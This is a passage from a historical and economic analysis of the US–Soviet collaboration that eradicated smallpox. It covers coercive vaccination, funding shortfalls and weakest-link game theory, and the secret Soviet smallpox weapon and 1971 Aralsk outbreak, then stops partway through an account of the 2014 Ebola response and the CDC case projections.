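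The WHO needed reliable information from every country before it could certify eradication. This was difficult because China, East Germany, North Korea and Vietnam were not taking part in the WHO when the campaign began, and South Africa had stopped taking part. The WHO did not have adequate communications with all countries until 1979. Certification followed that December, the same month Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan.

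### Local workers and the use of force

The superpowers supported the campaign, but people from the affected countries did most of the work. At times as many as 150,000 people worked on the campaign, while the WHO never had more than 150 professional staff on smallpox in any one year. India, Indonesia and Bangladesh came to produce all the vaccine they needed, and India later donated some to other countries.

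Vaccinators often needed local knowledge. In parts of West Africa, they had to win over the priests of a smallpox deity, and in rural Afghanistan they had to find ways to reach women and children who lived in seclusion. Afghan practitioners still inoculated people with powdered scabs from smallpox patients, which could start new outbreaks. The programme tried to persuade them to exchange the powder for vaccine and sought laws against the practice.

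Some vaccinators used force. According to Manela, pressure on people who refused ranged from persuasion and payment to legal threats and, in extreme cases, military-style raids. Manela cites a study by the historian Paul Greenough of intimidation and coercion in South Asia between 1973 and 1975. Lawrence Brilliant, an American doctor in the programme, described leading a team that broke into a tribal leader's home at night in what was then southern Bihar, India. The man believed his religion required him to resist, and the team vaccinated him after a violent struggle.

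The pressure on people who resisted vaccination came partly from official instructions, not only from a few overzealous individuals. A 1974 training manual in India told containment teams to be persistent, because resistance was usually relative, and to tell higher authorities about people who refused. Henderson did not take reports of resistance very seriously. In 1972 he told an Indian colleague that most of them came from lazy health officers who needed an excuse.

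Manela considers physical force unusual and finds no organised movement against the programme. But the goal and the method both encouraged coercion. Because eradication had to reach everyone, a single refusal near an outbreak could threaten the whole campaign. Some people refused mainly for reasons other than religion. A study in Dahomey (now Benin) and Togo found that traditional beliefs did not predict who would resist, and many people distrusted vaccinators because they associated officials with taxes and conscription. The American and Soviet governments both wanted the teams to complete eradication, so their agreement did not protect these people.

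### Henderson's account and Manela's

Henderson remembered only one occasion on which the Cold War intruded on the programme. A Swedish consultant had encouraged the staff with a passage from *The First Circle*, a novel by the Soviet dissident Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, about the "final inch" of any great task. The phrase became popular during the search for the last cases in the Horn of Africa. Ladnyi insisted that the final report mention neither the author nor the quotation. Henderson called this the only real failure in an otherwise highly satisfactory collaboration.

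Manela judges that the relationship was more fragile than Henderson suggests, and the evidence supports this. The Soviets objected to Henderson's appointment and investigated him before they accepted him, and their pledges lasted only a year. Henderson also told his staff to keep quiet about problems, so the relationship appeared smooth partly because of his own policy. The participants' memoirs and the official history are poor guides to disputes that the participants had agreed not to publicise.

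The arrangement was fragile, but it succeeded. It lasted through several changes in superpower relations, and Manela describes no year in which Moscow withheld its vaccine. It needed constant attention from people who wanted it to work, as most cooperation between rivals probably does.

### Why the collaboration lasted

Manela offers several explanations, one of which is that political leaders paid the programme little attention once they had approved it. Smallpox vaccine gave them little leverage over other governments, unlike food aid, which Johnson had tried to use to put pressure on India. Sencer's freedom to send staff to Bangladesh is good evidence for this view. But the lack of attention also had drawbacks. Fenner and colleagues note that the Geneva unit's independence let it make decisions quickly but made it harder to win support from governments and donors, and the campaign was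 short of money throughout. The explanation is also incomplete, since Henderson needed some help from the American and Soviet foreign ministries to use their diplomats.

Trust between mid-level officials explains more of the daily work. Henderson and Venediktov could settle problems that might otherwise have become public quarrels between their governments. They did not have to rely on trust alone, because the Soviets had investigated Henderson and independent laboratories tested the Soviet vaccine. The trust also covered only the programme, and Henderson learned nothing from his good relations with Soviet health officials about what the Soviet military was doing with the same virus.

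Manela also points to both governments' faith in modern science as the route to progress in poor countries. This faith made cooperation easier, because officials who disagreed about much else could accept a count of pocks as proof that a vaccine was too weak. But it did not give them a reason to start cooperating, since both governments already had it in 1958, when the United States showed no interest in the Soviet proposal, and it also inspired rival development projects across the Third World.

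The remaining explanation is that the WHO gave the rivals a neutral place to work and could take credit that neither would have conceded to the other. Henderson was careful about credit and always acknowledged that the Soviets had started the programme. Each superpower could still claim credit for its direct aid, so the WHO needed to take credit only for the overall result. American and Soviet scientists had worked together on polio vaccine trials without an international organisation in charge, but those trials needed only two governments to agree. The smallpox campaign needed access to dozens of countries, some of which would have distrusted a programme run from Washington or Moscow. Still, the WHO could help the rivals cooperate only once they wanted the same result. It had existed for nearly two decades before both superpowers backed the same smallpox programme, and some of its own officials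 obstructed the work.

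## Who paid for smallpox eradication, and why money ran short

The countries that had smallpox paid for most of its eradication. *Lessons and Benefits* reports that they spent about $200 million between 1967 and 1979, while international contributors spent $98 million. The $98 million comes from itemised accounts, but the $200 million is an estimate based on the finances of Bangladesh, Ethiopia, India and Indonesia and less complete data from other countries. In 1966 the Director-General forecast that the programme would need $48.5 million in international aid over ten years. International spending came to about twice that, though inflation explains part of the difference.

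Of the $98 million, $33.6 million came from the WHO's regular budget, which is funded by members' dues. Voluntary contributions to the WHO supplied another $37.6 million, direct aid between governments $24.3 million, and other UN bodies $2.5 million. The table lists the largest voluntary contributors, according to *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*. It leaves out dues, so the governments listed paid somewhat more than the table shows.

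| Contributor, 1967–1979 ($ million) | Total | Cash to the WHO | Goods to the WHO | Direct aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.0 | 6.3 | 1.3 | 17.4 |
| Sweden | 15.7 | 15.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Soviet Union | 8.8 | 0 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Netherlands | 2.8 | 2.6 | 0.2 | Under 0.1 |
| Canada | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | Under 0.1 |
| Japan Shipbuilding Industry Foundation | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| All governments and private donors | 64.6 | 31.9 | 8.4 | 24.3 |

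The dollar figures make the Soviet contribution look smaller than it was. The Soviet Union gave more than 1,400 million doses of vaccine directly to other governments, against about 190 million from the United States, though the Soviet count starts in 1958 and the dollar figures start in 1967. Separately, 27 countries gave the WHO 407 million doses between 1967 and 1979. More than 60 percent of these, or at least 244 million, were Soviet. The WHO's records count a dose as the amount needed to vaccinate one person by the older methods. The bifurcated needle used less vaccine, but some vaccine was wasted in the field, so the official history suggests counting two vaccinations for each dose the WHO sent out.

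Donors also set the value of the vaccine they gave, at an average of $17 per thousand doses, although producing the same amount in an industrialised country cost $30 to $40 in the early 1970s. At that cost, the 1,400 million Soviet doses would be worth $42 million to $56 million, more than everything the United States gave after 1967. But many of those doses date from before 1967, and Soviet production may have cost less. Which superpower gave more depends on how the vaccine is valued and which years are counted.

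### Why the last country decides the outcome

The economist Scott Barrett, in *Global Disease Eradication*, analyses eradication as a game, in which each country's best choice depends on what the others do. He begins with the share of people a country must vaccinate to stop a disease from spreading. If one patient would infect R₀ others in a population without immunity, that share is 1 − 1/R₀. For polio, R₀ is about 6, so a country must vaccinate five people in six, or 83 percent. A country that reaches this share eliminates the disease at home, but the disease is eradicated worldwide only when the country with the lowest coverage also reaches it.

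This makes eradication a weakest-link public good, meaning that every country benefits but success depends on the country that does least. Surveillance and containment let the smallpox teams manage with lower vaccination coverage, but they still depended on the weakest country. Botswana, for example, had an epidemic after travellers brought smallpox back from South Africa.

Weakest-link goods can be fairly easy to provide. If a country gains from eliminating a disease once all the others have, it only needs to be confident that they will. Barrett's model also includes a harder case, in which the last country would lose by eliminating the disease even after every other country had. It bears the whole cost of elimination at home, while most of the gain goes to countries that can stop vaccinating. Its neighbours' success weakens its motive further, because fewer travellers bring the disease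 in. *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?*, a systematic review, describes these two cases as the most likely for diseases that the world might eradicate.

India and Ethiopia were weak links in the smallpox campaign for different reasons. India had a strong incentive to eliminate the disease. *Eradication versus control* (Barrett, 2004) puts its gain at roughly $150 million a year and the extra cost of elimination at only about $17 million. But India had tried and failed because it lacked the technical and managerial skills, so it needed outside help. Ethiopia had less incentive because its smallpox was the mild form and famine was a much bigger problem, as *Towards the endgame and beyond* notes, so it needed others to pay.

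### A worked example

Suppose that twenty countries have eliminated a disease and one has not. Elimination would cost the last country 10 but gain it only 6, so it would not pay for elimination on its own. Each of the other twenty would gain 20, because it could stop vaccinating. The world would gain 406 at a cost of 10.

A payment of just over 4 would make elimination worthwhile for the last country, so it would have to be paid but not forced to act. Any of the twenty could pay this alone and still come out nearly 16 ahead. The table shows what one potential donor ends up with, rounding the payment to 4.

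| The donor's choice | If another donor pays | If nobody else pays |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 16 | 16 |
| Wait | 20 | 0 |

A donor that expects somebody else to pay does better by waiting. If all twenty wait, the last country gets nothing and the disease survives. This is free riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it. It is a fairly mild form, because a donor convinced that nobody else would pay would have good reason to pay alone. The most likely result is therefore delay or too little money, and the donors may still pay in the end.

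### Why control gives donors less reason to pay

Ordinary disease control has no such turning point, since each contribution reduces the disease a little. Suppose twenty donors can each give 1 to a control programme, and every unit given brings each donor a benefit of 0.15. If all of them give, each receives a benefit of 3. But a donor's own contribution brings it only 0.15, so it does better by keeping its money, whether or not the others give.

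The incentives to control a disease can be even weaker in practice. Barrett points out that when one country controls a disease better, its neighbours import fewer cases and can relax their own efforts. Rich countries that have eliminated a disease at home also gain little directly from paying to control it elsewhere. When Barrett wrote, paying for measles control abroad was essentially charity for these countries, even though measles was killing about 750,000 children a year in developing countries.

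The example leaves out the risk that eradication fails, in which case donors must go on vaccinating and get little for their money. With the example's figures, a donor should pay 4 for a gain of 20 only if it thinks the chance of success is better than one in five. The failed malaria campaign had given donors a strong reason to doubt promises of eradication. *Control and Eradication*, by Miller, Barrett and Henderson, puts that campaign's cost at more than $2 billion.

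### How economists reached more than 400 to 1

The possible gain from eradicating smallpox was so large that even a small chance of success would have justified the cost. Barrett takes $1.35 billion as the world's annual saving. At a discount rate of 3 percent, saving that amount every year forever has a present value of $45 billion, which is 450 times the international spending of about $100 million. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, puts the benefit–cost ratio at more than 400 to 1.

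The calculation leaves out the $200 million that the endemic countries spent, because Barrett is measuring the extra cost of eradication over control, and these countries would have spent money on smallpox anyway. Including their $200 million lowers the ratio to about 150 to 1. *Global Disease Eradication* gives another figure, 90 to 1, without showing the calculation. A total cost of $300 million and a discount rate of 5 percent would produce exactly that ratio.

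The annual saving is a rough estimate. According to *Lessons and Benefits*, about $1 billion of it is production lost through some 1.5 million deaths a year in developing countries. That figure comes from an Indian study that implied an average loss of about $825 per death. Vaccination there cost about $50 million a year and patient care more than $20 million. Industrialised countries account for the remaining $350 million or so, but only the American part is based on a detailed study. An article by John Wickett puts the cost of vaccination, quarantine and the treatment of complications at $1 billion a year worldwide, more than twice the official history's figures for similar costs.

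By most standards, valuing a life at $825 greatly understates the benefit. But the calculation also assumes that smallpox would have cost as much every year, forever, as it did in 1967, although it was already disappearing from one country after another. These objections make the exact ratio unreliable, but the benefit could be fifty times smaller than Barrett's estimate and still exceed everything that donors and endemic countries spent.

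The United States could have paid the campaign's entire international cost itself and still saved far more than it spent. A 1968 study estimated that protecting the country from smallpox cost $150 million a year, including $92.8 million for vaccination and $41.7 million in lost work. Barrett puts the present value of this saving at about $5 billion, 50 times the international cost. On these numbers, paying that cost would have been worthwhile even if the campaign had only slightly more than a 2 percent chance of success.

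Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox* repeats a popular claim that the United States recovers everything it contributed every 26 days. The claim comes from Lawrence Brilliant, the doctor who described the forced vaccination in Bihar. With contributions of $25 million and savings of $150 million a year, recovery would take about 61 days. To recover the money in 26 days, the country would have to save about $350 million a year, which is the estimate for all the industrialised countries combined. Brilliant may have used later prices or a different total for the contributions, so the claim is not necessarily wrong, but it does not follow from the figures that usually accompany it.

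### Why the money still ran short

Barrett concludes from theory that free riding should not stop a campaign if one country would gain by paying the whole bill. But he finds that raising money was difficult and that eradication very nearly failed. Henderson, in a recollection Barrett cites, said cash donations totaled less than $200,000 a year in the first seven years. In July 1975 the Geneva unit estimated that it would need $1.56 million for 1976 on top of the WHO's regular budget, but it had $345,000. The following February, when Ethiopia was the only country with known smallpox, Henderson wrote that money for the work there would run out in April or May.

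Barrett offers two explanations for the shortage of money. The first is that governments may have hoped others would pay, or thought it unfair to bear the cost of a benefit that everyone would share. The second is that although each country stood to gain a great deal, the gains were spread thinly across its population, so no group had much reason to lobby for the campaign. Rotary International later did this for the polio campaign, giving its own money and pressing governments to give theirs.

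Donors also held back because they doubted that eradication was possible. The UN children's agency, UNICEF, gave $427,878 for smallpox vaccine and equipment up to 1972, then stopped because of the malaria campaign's disappointing results. But doubt cannot explain the shortage of 1976, when smallpox was nearly gone. By then a government could more easily assume that others would not let the campaign fail so close to the end, so Barrett's first explanation fits the last years better than the early ones.

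Government budgets added to the problem because officials usually planned for three to five years, as *Lessons and Benefits* observes, and the largest savings came after that. The $5 billion benefit to the United States was the sum of savings over many decades. A health minister with a fixed annual budget would have found it easier to defend spending on patients who were already ill.

The WHO also struggled to move its own money to where smallpox remained. In 1970 its regional office for the Americas had $569,000 for smallpox, though Henderson reported general agreement that it could hardly spend more than $300,000 a year. The regional director accepted the analysis but wanted more money for malaria in return, and the Director-General left the allocation unchanged, according to *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*. At the end of 1974 the WHO was asking donors for an extra $3.3 million for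 smallpox while planning to cut its own smallpox allocations by 29 percent. Henderson learned of the cut from the printed budget. The planned cut must have made the appeal less convincing, though it was not free riding in Barrett's sense.

### Did competition for prestige help?

Prestige could, in principle, stop donors from waiting for each other to pay. If the donor in the worked example also gained prestige worth 5 by paying, it would end up with 21 instead of the 20 it would get by waiting, so it would pay even if it expected somebody else to do so. But rivalry can also discourage a state from paying when the money would help the other side's project, as when the United States responded coolly to the Soviet proposal of 1958.

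The early accounts suggest that prestige did help. Direct aid made up more than half of international spending from 1967 to 1970, and most of it was American or Soviet. Each government could point to countries it had helped. The Center for Global Development also says that American support and long-standing Soviet pressure together made Candau revive the eradication plans. This doesn't prove that rivalry made the two governments give more, since both also had practical reasons to end smallpox.

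Countries seeking prestige had less reason to pay for things that nobody noticed, such as petrol, vehicle repairs and the living expenses of local staff. The campaign needed cash for these, and the Soviet Union gave none. Direct aid fell from $3.9 million in 1970 to just under $1 million in 1973. There were good reasons for the fall, because western and central Africa had eliminated smallpox and India was making more of its own vaccine, but the money saved did not go to the countries that still had the disease. Total international spending fell from $7.3 million to $5.0 million over the same period, although smallpox was still spreading in South Asia and Ethiopia.

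Sweden, a neutral country, did the most to fill the gap. It gave more than $9 million for India between 1974 and 1976, and joined Norway and Denmark in giving more than $5 million for Bangladesh. Nearly half of all the cash donated to the WHO for smallpox came from Sweden. The United States paid for much of the work in Ethiopia, including almost $2 million to lease helicopters, but superpower competition was not a reliable source of money in the final years. The programme's staff had to ask for each contribution in person, often several times.

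## The secret Soviet smallpox weapon during the campaign

While Soviet health officials were giving away vaccine to end smallpox, the Soviet defence ministry was developing the virus as a weapon. By 1954 the ministry had built a large test site for biological weapons on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea, between Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan. In 1971 smallpox broke out in Aralsk, a port of about 50,000 people on the sea's northern shore, and the Soviet government kept it secret. The outbreak became widely known only in 2002, when Tucker and Zilinskas published a translation of the Soviet health officials' report in *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan*.

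### The outbreak at Aralsk

The first patient was a 24-year-old fisheries scientist who came home to Aralsk in August 1971 after a research voyage on the *Lev Berg*. She had a fever and then a rash, but her doctor did not recognise smallpox. Another doctor saw her nine-year-old brother on 30 August and diagnosed hives. The Soviet Union had reported no smallpox for ten years, so these mistakes were understandable, but they let the virus spread for several weeks. Doctors first suspected smallpox on 21 September, when they examined a young teacher from the boy's school.

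Ten people fell ill. The teacher and two babies died, and according to the medical records they were the only patients who had never received the vaccine. The authorities stopped almost all traffic in and out of the city and isolated hundreds of people, some of them at a children's summer camp. They vaccinated nearly 50,000 residents in about two weeks. The last patient fell ill on 2 October.

International rules required the Soviet government to report the outbreak to the WHO, but it did not. Alan Zelicoff, a physician at Sandia National Laboratories who analysed the outbreak for Tucker and Zilinskas, thinks the patients' blood samples probably went to the Institute for Viral Preparations in Moscow. If he is right, the Moscow scientists Henderson relied on for diagnoses knew of an outbreak their government was hiding from him.

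Zelicoff treats the failure to report as a sign that the outbreak had a sinister source. Jack Woodall, a specialist in emerging diseases, replied in a commentary collected by Tucker and Zilinskas that the Soviet authorities routinely concealed epidemics. Iran and Iraq were also hiding smallpox at about this time, so the Soviet silence is weak evidence of a weapons test.

### How the report became public

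In November 2001 Pyotr Burgasov, a retired general and former chief sanitary physician of the Soviet Union, told the newspaper *Moscow News* that a weapons test had caused the outbreak. At about the same time Bakyt Atshabar, the director of a quarantine institute in Kazakhstan, gave the 1971 report to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies in Monterey, California. Local health officials had sent the report to the head of the institute's Soviet predecessor.

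The Center released the translation and Zelicoff's analysis in June 2002. Someone had recently sent anthrax through the American mail, and the US government was debating whether to resume vaccinating the public against smallpox. Zelicoff presented his findings at a meeting on that question and argued that relying on the existing vaccine was risky. Henderson complained that the work seemed designed for media coverage. The dispute over Aralsk therefore also concerned American vaccination policy, which probably made both men less patient with each other's evidence.

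### The evidence for a weapons test

Smallpox usually takes 11 to 15 days to cause symptoms. The brother fell ill around 27 August, so Zelicoff infers that his sister fell ill around 11 August and caught the virus around 30 July. The *Lev Berg* was then probably south of the island, and the wind usually blew from the north. The sister told Zelicoff by telephone in May 2002 that she had never left the ship, because only the men could go ashore, and that nobody else on board had fallen ill.

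The Soviet officials thought she had most likely caught smallpox in a port. They recorded that she went ashore on 29 July, 31 July and 4 August, and that she fell ill on 6 August. But if she fell ill then, she had most likely caught the virus before the ship reached any of the three ports, which undermines their explanation. Zelicoff's later date for her illness fits the port calls of 29 and 31 July as well as it fits a weapons test, so the timing cannot show where she was infected, and much depends on whether she went ashore.

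She gave her account 31 years after the officials gave theirs, but she had no obvious reason to lie, whereas they may have had a secret to protect. Woodall noticed that their report contains details a forger would hardly have needed. The officials wrote that she bought a towel, some fabric and a dress on 4 August, although they thought this port call was too late to explain her infection. They also wrote that a friend on board fell ill a day before she did, which contradicts her memory.

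Burgasov's statement is the most direct evidence. He said the ship came within 15 kilometres of the island, although it was supposed to stay at least 40 kilometres away, and that the virus reached a technician working on deck. When he told Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, Andropov ordered him not to say another word about it. Burgasov was senior enough to know what had happened, and he described the ship, the technician and the spread of the disease in Aralsk before the Soviet report became public.

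He was also an unreliable witness. He wrongly claimed that everyone infected in Aralsk had died, and he had spent years blaming contaminated meat for an anthrax outbreak that came from a military laboratory. Orent (2002), in *A Deadly Recipe*, quotes an American scientist who found him "very comfortable with lying". Still, his account of Aralsk is more credible than his story about anthrax, because it exposed the weapons programme instead of protecting it.

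### Natural importation and other objections

Afghanistan reported 1,030 cases of smallpox in 1970 and 482 in the first eight months of 1971. The disease had also reached north-eastern Iran, near the Soviet border, by October 1970. Woodall argued that smallpox could have followed the trade routes north to the Aral Sea, and Henderson at first made a similar objection. Zilinskas told the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL (2002) that the virus would have had to cross Uzbekistan or Turkmenistan without causing any other outbreak. But the Soviet government kept the Aralsk outbreak secret for thirty years, and it could have hidden others.

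Woodall also doubted that airborne virus could have infected anyone so far from the island. He concluded that there was not enough evidence to choose between infection in a port and a weapons test. Peter Jahrling, a US Army smallpox expert, found the case for a test convincing. Henderson accepted in his written commentary that a test was possible, but rejected Zelicoff's suggestion that the virus was unusually dangerous.

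That suggestion rested mainly on the three deaths, all from haemorrhagic smallpox, a form with severe bleeding that accounted for only about 2 percent of more than 10,000 cases in an Indian study. Zelicoff also thought the virus might partly resist the vaccine, because it infected vaccinated people. Henderson answered that a single childhood vaccination gives little protection after 20 or 30 years. The city's vaccination programme had also been poor. Many children who had contact with the sick boy had no vaccination scars, although their records listed them as vaccinated. The ordinary vaccine also helped end the outbreak. Henderson's argument is stronger, and ten patients are too few to show that a strain was unusual.

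Soviet officials documented the outbreak and the WHO received no report of it, so both the outbreak and its concealment are certain. A weapons test is a more likely cause than infection in a port, but the evidence for it is mainly what two people remembered three decades later. No known document records a smallpox test on the island in 1971, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's Al Zelicoff searches for clues to Soviet super smallpox strain*. The log could show where the ship sailed, and a surviving sample could show whether the virus matched the Afghan strains. In July 2002 Zelicoff, Jahrling and others asked Lev Sandakhchiev, the director of the Russian laboratory Vector, to help obtain such information. Orent reports that Vector's scientists denied knowing of the strain or even the outbreak.

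### What former insiders say about the weapon

In April 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the Soviet biological weapons programme had continued for some 20 years in violation of a treaty. Most of what is known about the smallpox weapon itself comes from people who worked in the programme.

The best-known source is Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that secretly worked on weapons. He defected to the United States in 1992. He says that a military institute at Zagorsk, near Moscow, received orders in the 1960s to develop weapons from viruses, including smallpox. Sergei Popov, who worked at Biopreparat for more than 16 years, dates the smallpox weapon to the early 1970s and says it was tested on the island. Neither man claims to have witnessed a test in 1971. Alibek told RFE/RL that he had left the island's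 smallpox tests out of his memoirs because he knew of them only from hearsay.

The testimony of Alibek, Popov and Burgasov makes it very likely that the weapon existed, but its scale and quality are much less certain. *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era*, a scientific review, cites Alibek's claim that the Soviet Union made a weapon after expanding its research in the 1980s, and adds that very little is known about the results. Popov dates the weapon about a decade earlier. The two men may have had different versions in mind.

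Alibek has also said that the Soviets chose a strain from India because it was especially lethal. The claim is plausible, since smallpox killed a larger share of its victims in South Asia than in Africa, but his word is the only evidence for it. Nobody outside Russia has established whether this strain was connected to the Aralsk outbreak.

The US government knew almost nothing of this at the time. Tucker and Zilinskas reviewed American intelligence assessments from the 1950s to the 1970s and found that they contained no firm evidence of a Soviet biological weapons programme. Western governments apparently first heard of the smallpox work when British intelligence questioned the defector Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989, nine years after the World Health Assembly declared smallpox eradicated.

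### A treaty without inspections

A smallpox test in 1971 would not have broken international law on weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons in war, but states could still develop, produce and store them. The Biological Weapons Convention banned these activities too. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in April 1972, about six months after the outbreak. Shortly after agreeing to sign, the Soviet leadership ordered a large expansion of its weapons programme, which employed some 60,000 people by the late 1980s.

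The convention had no effective way to check whether its members complied. It also allowed them to keep dangerous microbes for protective and other peaceful purposes, and a laboratory can switch from peaceful work to weapons without looking very different from outside. The Zagorsk institute began by improving immunisation against smallpox before it turned to weapons.

The weakness became obvious in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. Orent counts 68 deaths, while Tucker and Zilinskas count at least 85. Western governments suspected a violation of the convention, but the Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate. Yeltsin admitted the truth thirteen years later, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. Foreign laboratories could test Soviet smallpox vaccine, but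 the convention gave outsiders no comparable way to check Soviet weapons work.

### How eradication made the weapon more useful

In 1980 the WHO recommended that countries stop vaccinating against smallpox, because the vaccine's side effects had become a greater risk than the disease. Ending vaccination provided the saving that justified eradication, but it also left each new generation without immunity. A virus that vaccinated populations could resist fairly well became more dangerous every year. *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases* notes that some governments kept vaccinating their soldiers for this reason. According to *Bioterrorism as a public health threat*, a Russian weapons expert told American scientists in 1994 that his colleagues ranked smallpox first among the agents an attacker was likely to use.

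The Soviet Union may have pursued both eradication and a smallpox weapon because its health ministry wanted to end the disease, its defence ministry wanted a weapon, and the leadership let both proceed. It is unlikely to have promoted eradication to leave its enemies vulnerable to such a weapon, because it proposed eradication in 1958 and the evidence for work on the weapon is firm only from the 1960s. Ending vaccination would also leave Soviet citizens exposed to any smallpox that escaped.

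The two governments could cooperate against smallpox without being honest about military work on the same virus, and years of cooperation did not make the Soviet government more honest about it. The campaign needed reliable vaccine and case reports, but it could succeed without information about military laboratories. The cooperation might not have survived disclosure, however. American officials had suspicions but no proof, and a president who knew about the weapon might have found it hard to defend a joint programme.

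A Soviet deputy health minister sat on the commission that certified eradication in 1979, according to Cali Slair's *Smallpox: Eradicated but Not Erased*. The Soviet health authorities knew about the Aralsk outbreak but had not reported it to the WHO. The last imported case they had reported dated from 1961. The omission did not make the certification wrong, because the outbreak had ended eight years earlier. If smallpox had spread undetected from Aralsk, the secrecy would have been far more serious, since the WHO's teams would not have known where to look.

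### The virus stocks that remain

After eradication the WHO authorised two laboratories, the CDC in Atlanta and the Moscow institute, to keep the virus. Russia later moved its stock to Vector, in Siberia, without the WHO's prior approval. Slair dates the move to 1993 and Jahrling to 1994. The WHO has called for the destruction of both stocks since 1990, but the Assembly has repeatedly postponed it.

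The United States and Russia have been on the same side of this dispute. At the 2011 Assembly they led the campaign to keep the virus, while Iran led the countries that wanted to destroy it. KFF, an American health policy organisation, reported that the United States wanted a five-year delay but delegates agreed to only three. Those who want to keep the virus argue that scientists still need it to develop drugs, vaccines and tests. Their opponents fear an accident or theft. The People's Health Movement, a network of health activists that favours destruction, points out that by 2019 the WHO's advisers saw no need for live virus in vaccine research beyond the studies already approved. The advisers still wanted it for developing antiviral drugs.

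In its latest decision, in 2024, the Assembly endorsed keeping the virus for research. It plans to review the question in 2029 or sooner, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. The agenda for the May 2026 Assembly had no separate item on the stocks.

WHO inspectors visit both laboratories every two years. The WHO reports that they inspected the CDC from 27 April to 1 May 2026 and found nothing that needed immediate correction, but asked for a plan for further improvements. The inspections cover only the stocks that the two governments have declared, so they cannot rule out a secret stock elsewhere. Destroying the declared stocks would not remove that risk either.

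## The 2014 Ebola epidemic and the US-led mobilisation

The smallpox campaign survived years of hesitation, but governments had only months to act on the Ebola epidemic of 2014. The epidemic began in December 2013, when a young boy died of a fever in a remote village in Guinea. *Operation United Assistance* (2016), a study by Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, part of the US military's Joint Staff, reports that his sister, his pregnant mother and several visitors to their home died after him. No doctor had seen the boy, and three months passed before a laboratory confirmed the virus.

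The first report of the epidemic, on 22 March 2014, was of 49 cases in Guinea, and the CDC sent a team within a week. By early May the outbreak seemed to be fading, as earlier Ebola outbreaks had. Deborah Malac, the American ambassador to Liberia, recalled that the epidemiologists there "thought that the outbreak was over and went home". But cases rose again in June, and the virus reached Monrovia, the Liberian capital. In late June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) declared the epidemic out of control.

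Reported cases in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone rose from 528 in mid-June 2014 to 5,335 in mid-September (Lupel and Snyder, 2017, *The Mission to Stop Ebola*). By June 2016 the epidemic had infected more than 28,600 people and killed more than 11,300 (Huang, 2017, *China's Response to the 2014 Ebola Outbreak in West Africa*).

### Why the alarm came late

The WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern on 8 August, four and a half months after the first report and about six weeks after MSF's warning. MSF criticised the delay. The WHO was already handling several other emergencies and could not send the medical teams that West Africa needed. Its estimate of the money required rose from $71 million in early August to $600 million in early September, but donors did not respond on that scale until later in the year.

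UN agencies also disagreed about who should lead. The WHO at first saw the epidemic mainly as a health problem. Other agencies saw a wider crisis of food, schooling and public order, but they had no expertise in Ebola and did not take over. Many aid groups were afraid to send staff, partly because for months no Western government had agreed to evacuate foreign workers who became infected. Airlines and shipping companies cut their services, which made it harder to bring in people and equipment.

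A shortage of money excuses the WHO's lack of doctors and field hospitals, but not its delay in declaring an emergency, since an earlier declaration would have cost almost nothing. Other organisations were slow too. Frieden and Damon (2015) write in *Ebola in West Africa* that the epidemic outpaced everyone's response for months, including that of the CDC, which Frieden directed.

Nigeria's experience suggests that an earlier response could have worked. A traveller from Liberia brought Ebola to Nigeria in July 2014, and CDC experts reached Lagos within 72 hours. Nigerian teams, many of them from the country's polio programme, traced more than 800 contacts and made 19,000 visits to them. The virus infected only 19 more people. Nigeria had more trained staff than its neighbours and faced a single imported case, so an earlier response might not have worked as well in Guinea.

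### The American decision

In the first week of August, the American ambassadors in the three countries declared disasters. This allowed USAID to send a disaster assistance response team, a group of civilian specialists who normally deal with earthquakes and hurricanes. Almost six weeks then passed before President Obama announced a military operation.

According to Smith, Obama asked for daily briefings and telephoned heads of state around the world with specific requests for health workers, treatment units, laboratories and protective gear. Smith asked officials from four departments and agencies whether more civilian aid would be enough to outpace the spread of the virus, and all of them said no.

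Smith dates this decision to late September, but the Joint Staff issued its main orders on 12 and 15 September, and Obama announced the deployment of 3,000 troops on 16 September. Major General Darryl Williams had arrived in Liberia less than a day earlier, with 13 officers, for a few days of fact-finding. His staff were surprised to hear the president say that Williams was in charge of the operation.

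### The CDC projection

The best-known forecast of the epidemic, *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, used a spreadsheet model that Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues built at the CDC. In the model, susceptible people caught the virus, incubated it, became infectious, and then recovered or died. The researchers fitted the model to cases reported in Liberia and Sierra Leone up to late August, when the total was doubling about every 20 days.

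Exponential growth explains most of the alarming result. The two countries had reported 2,914 cases by 31 August, and at a doubling time of 20 days, that number would double seven times by 20 January 2015. This 128-fold increase would make about 373,000 cases. Liberian cases were doubling faster than the average, and the model's total was 550,000.

The researchers then adjusted for unreported cases. They used the model to predict how many hospital beds Ebola patients would occupy on 28 August and compared this with experts' estimates of the beds actually in use. The comparison gave a correction factor of 2.5, which raised the total to 1.4 million. According to *What Factors Might Have Led to the Emergence of Ebola*, the WHO thought in late August that the true number of cases was two to four times the reported number, so the factor was plausible. But it was based on experts' estimates of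 bed use on a single day, and it could change over time.

Both totals assumed no further government measures and no change in people's behaviour. Meltzer and colleagues warned that it might be better to limit such projections to about three months, but the January figure was for almost five months ahead. They wrote that the higher projections would become "very unlikely" as new help arrived. The model was fairly accurate over the first two weeks, overestimating cases in Liberia by 8.8 percent and underestimating them in Sierra Leone by 7.6 percent.

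In the model, the epidemic declined once about 70 percent of patients were in treatment units or in other settings with a lower risk of transmission, including safe burial for those who died. An epidemic shrinks when each patient infects fewer than one other person on average, and patients in treatment units infected fewer than that. New cases peaked at 1,335 a day if the expansion of treatment units began on 23 September, and at 4,178 a day if it began a month later.

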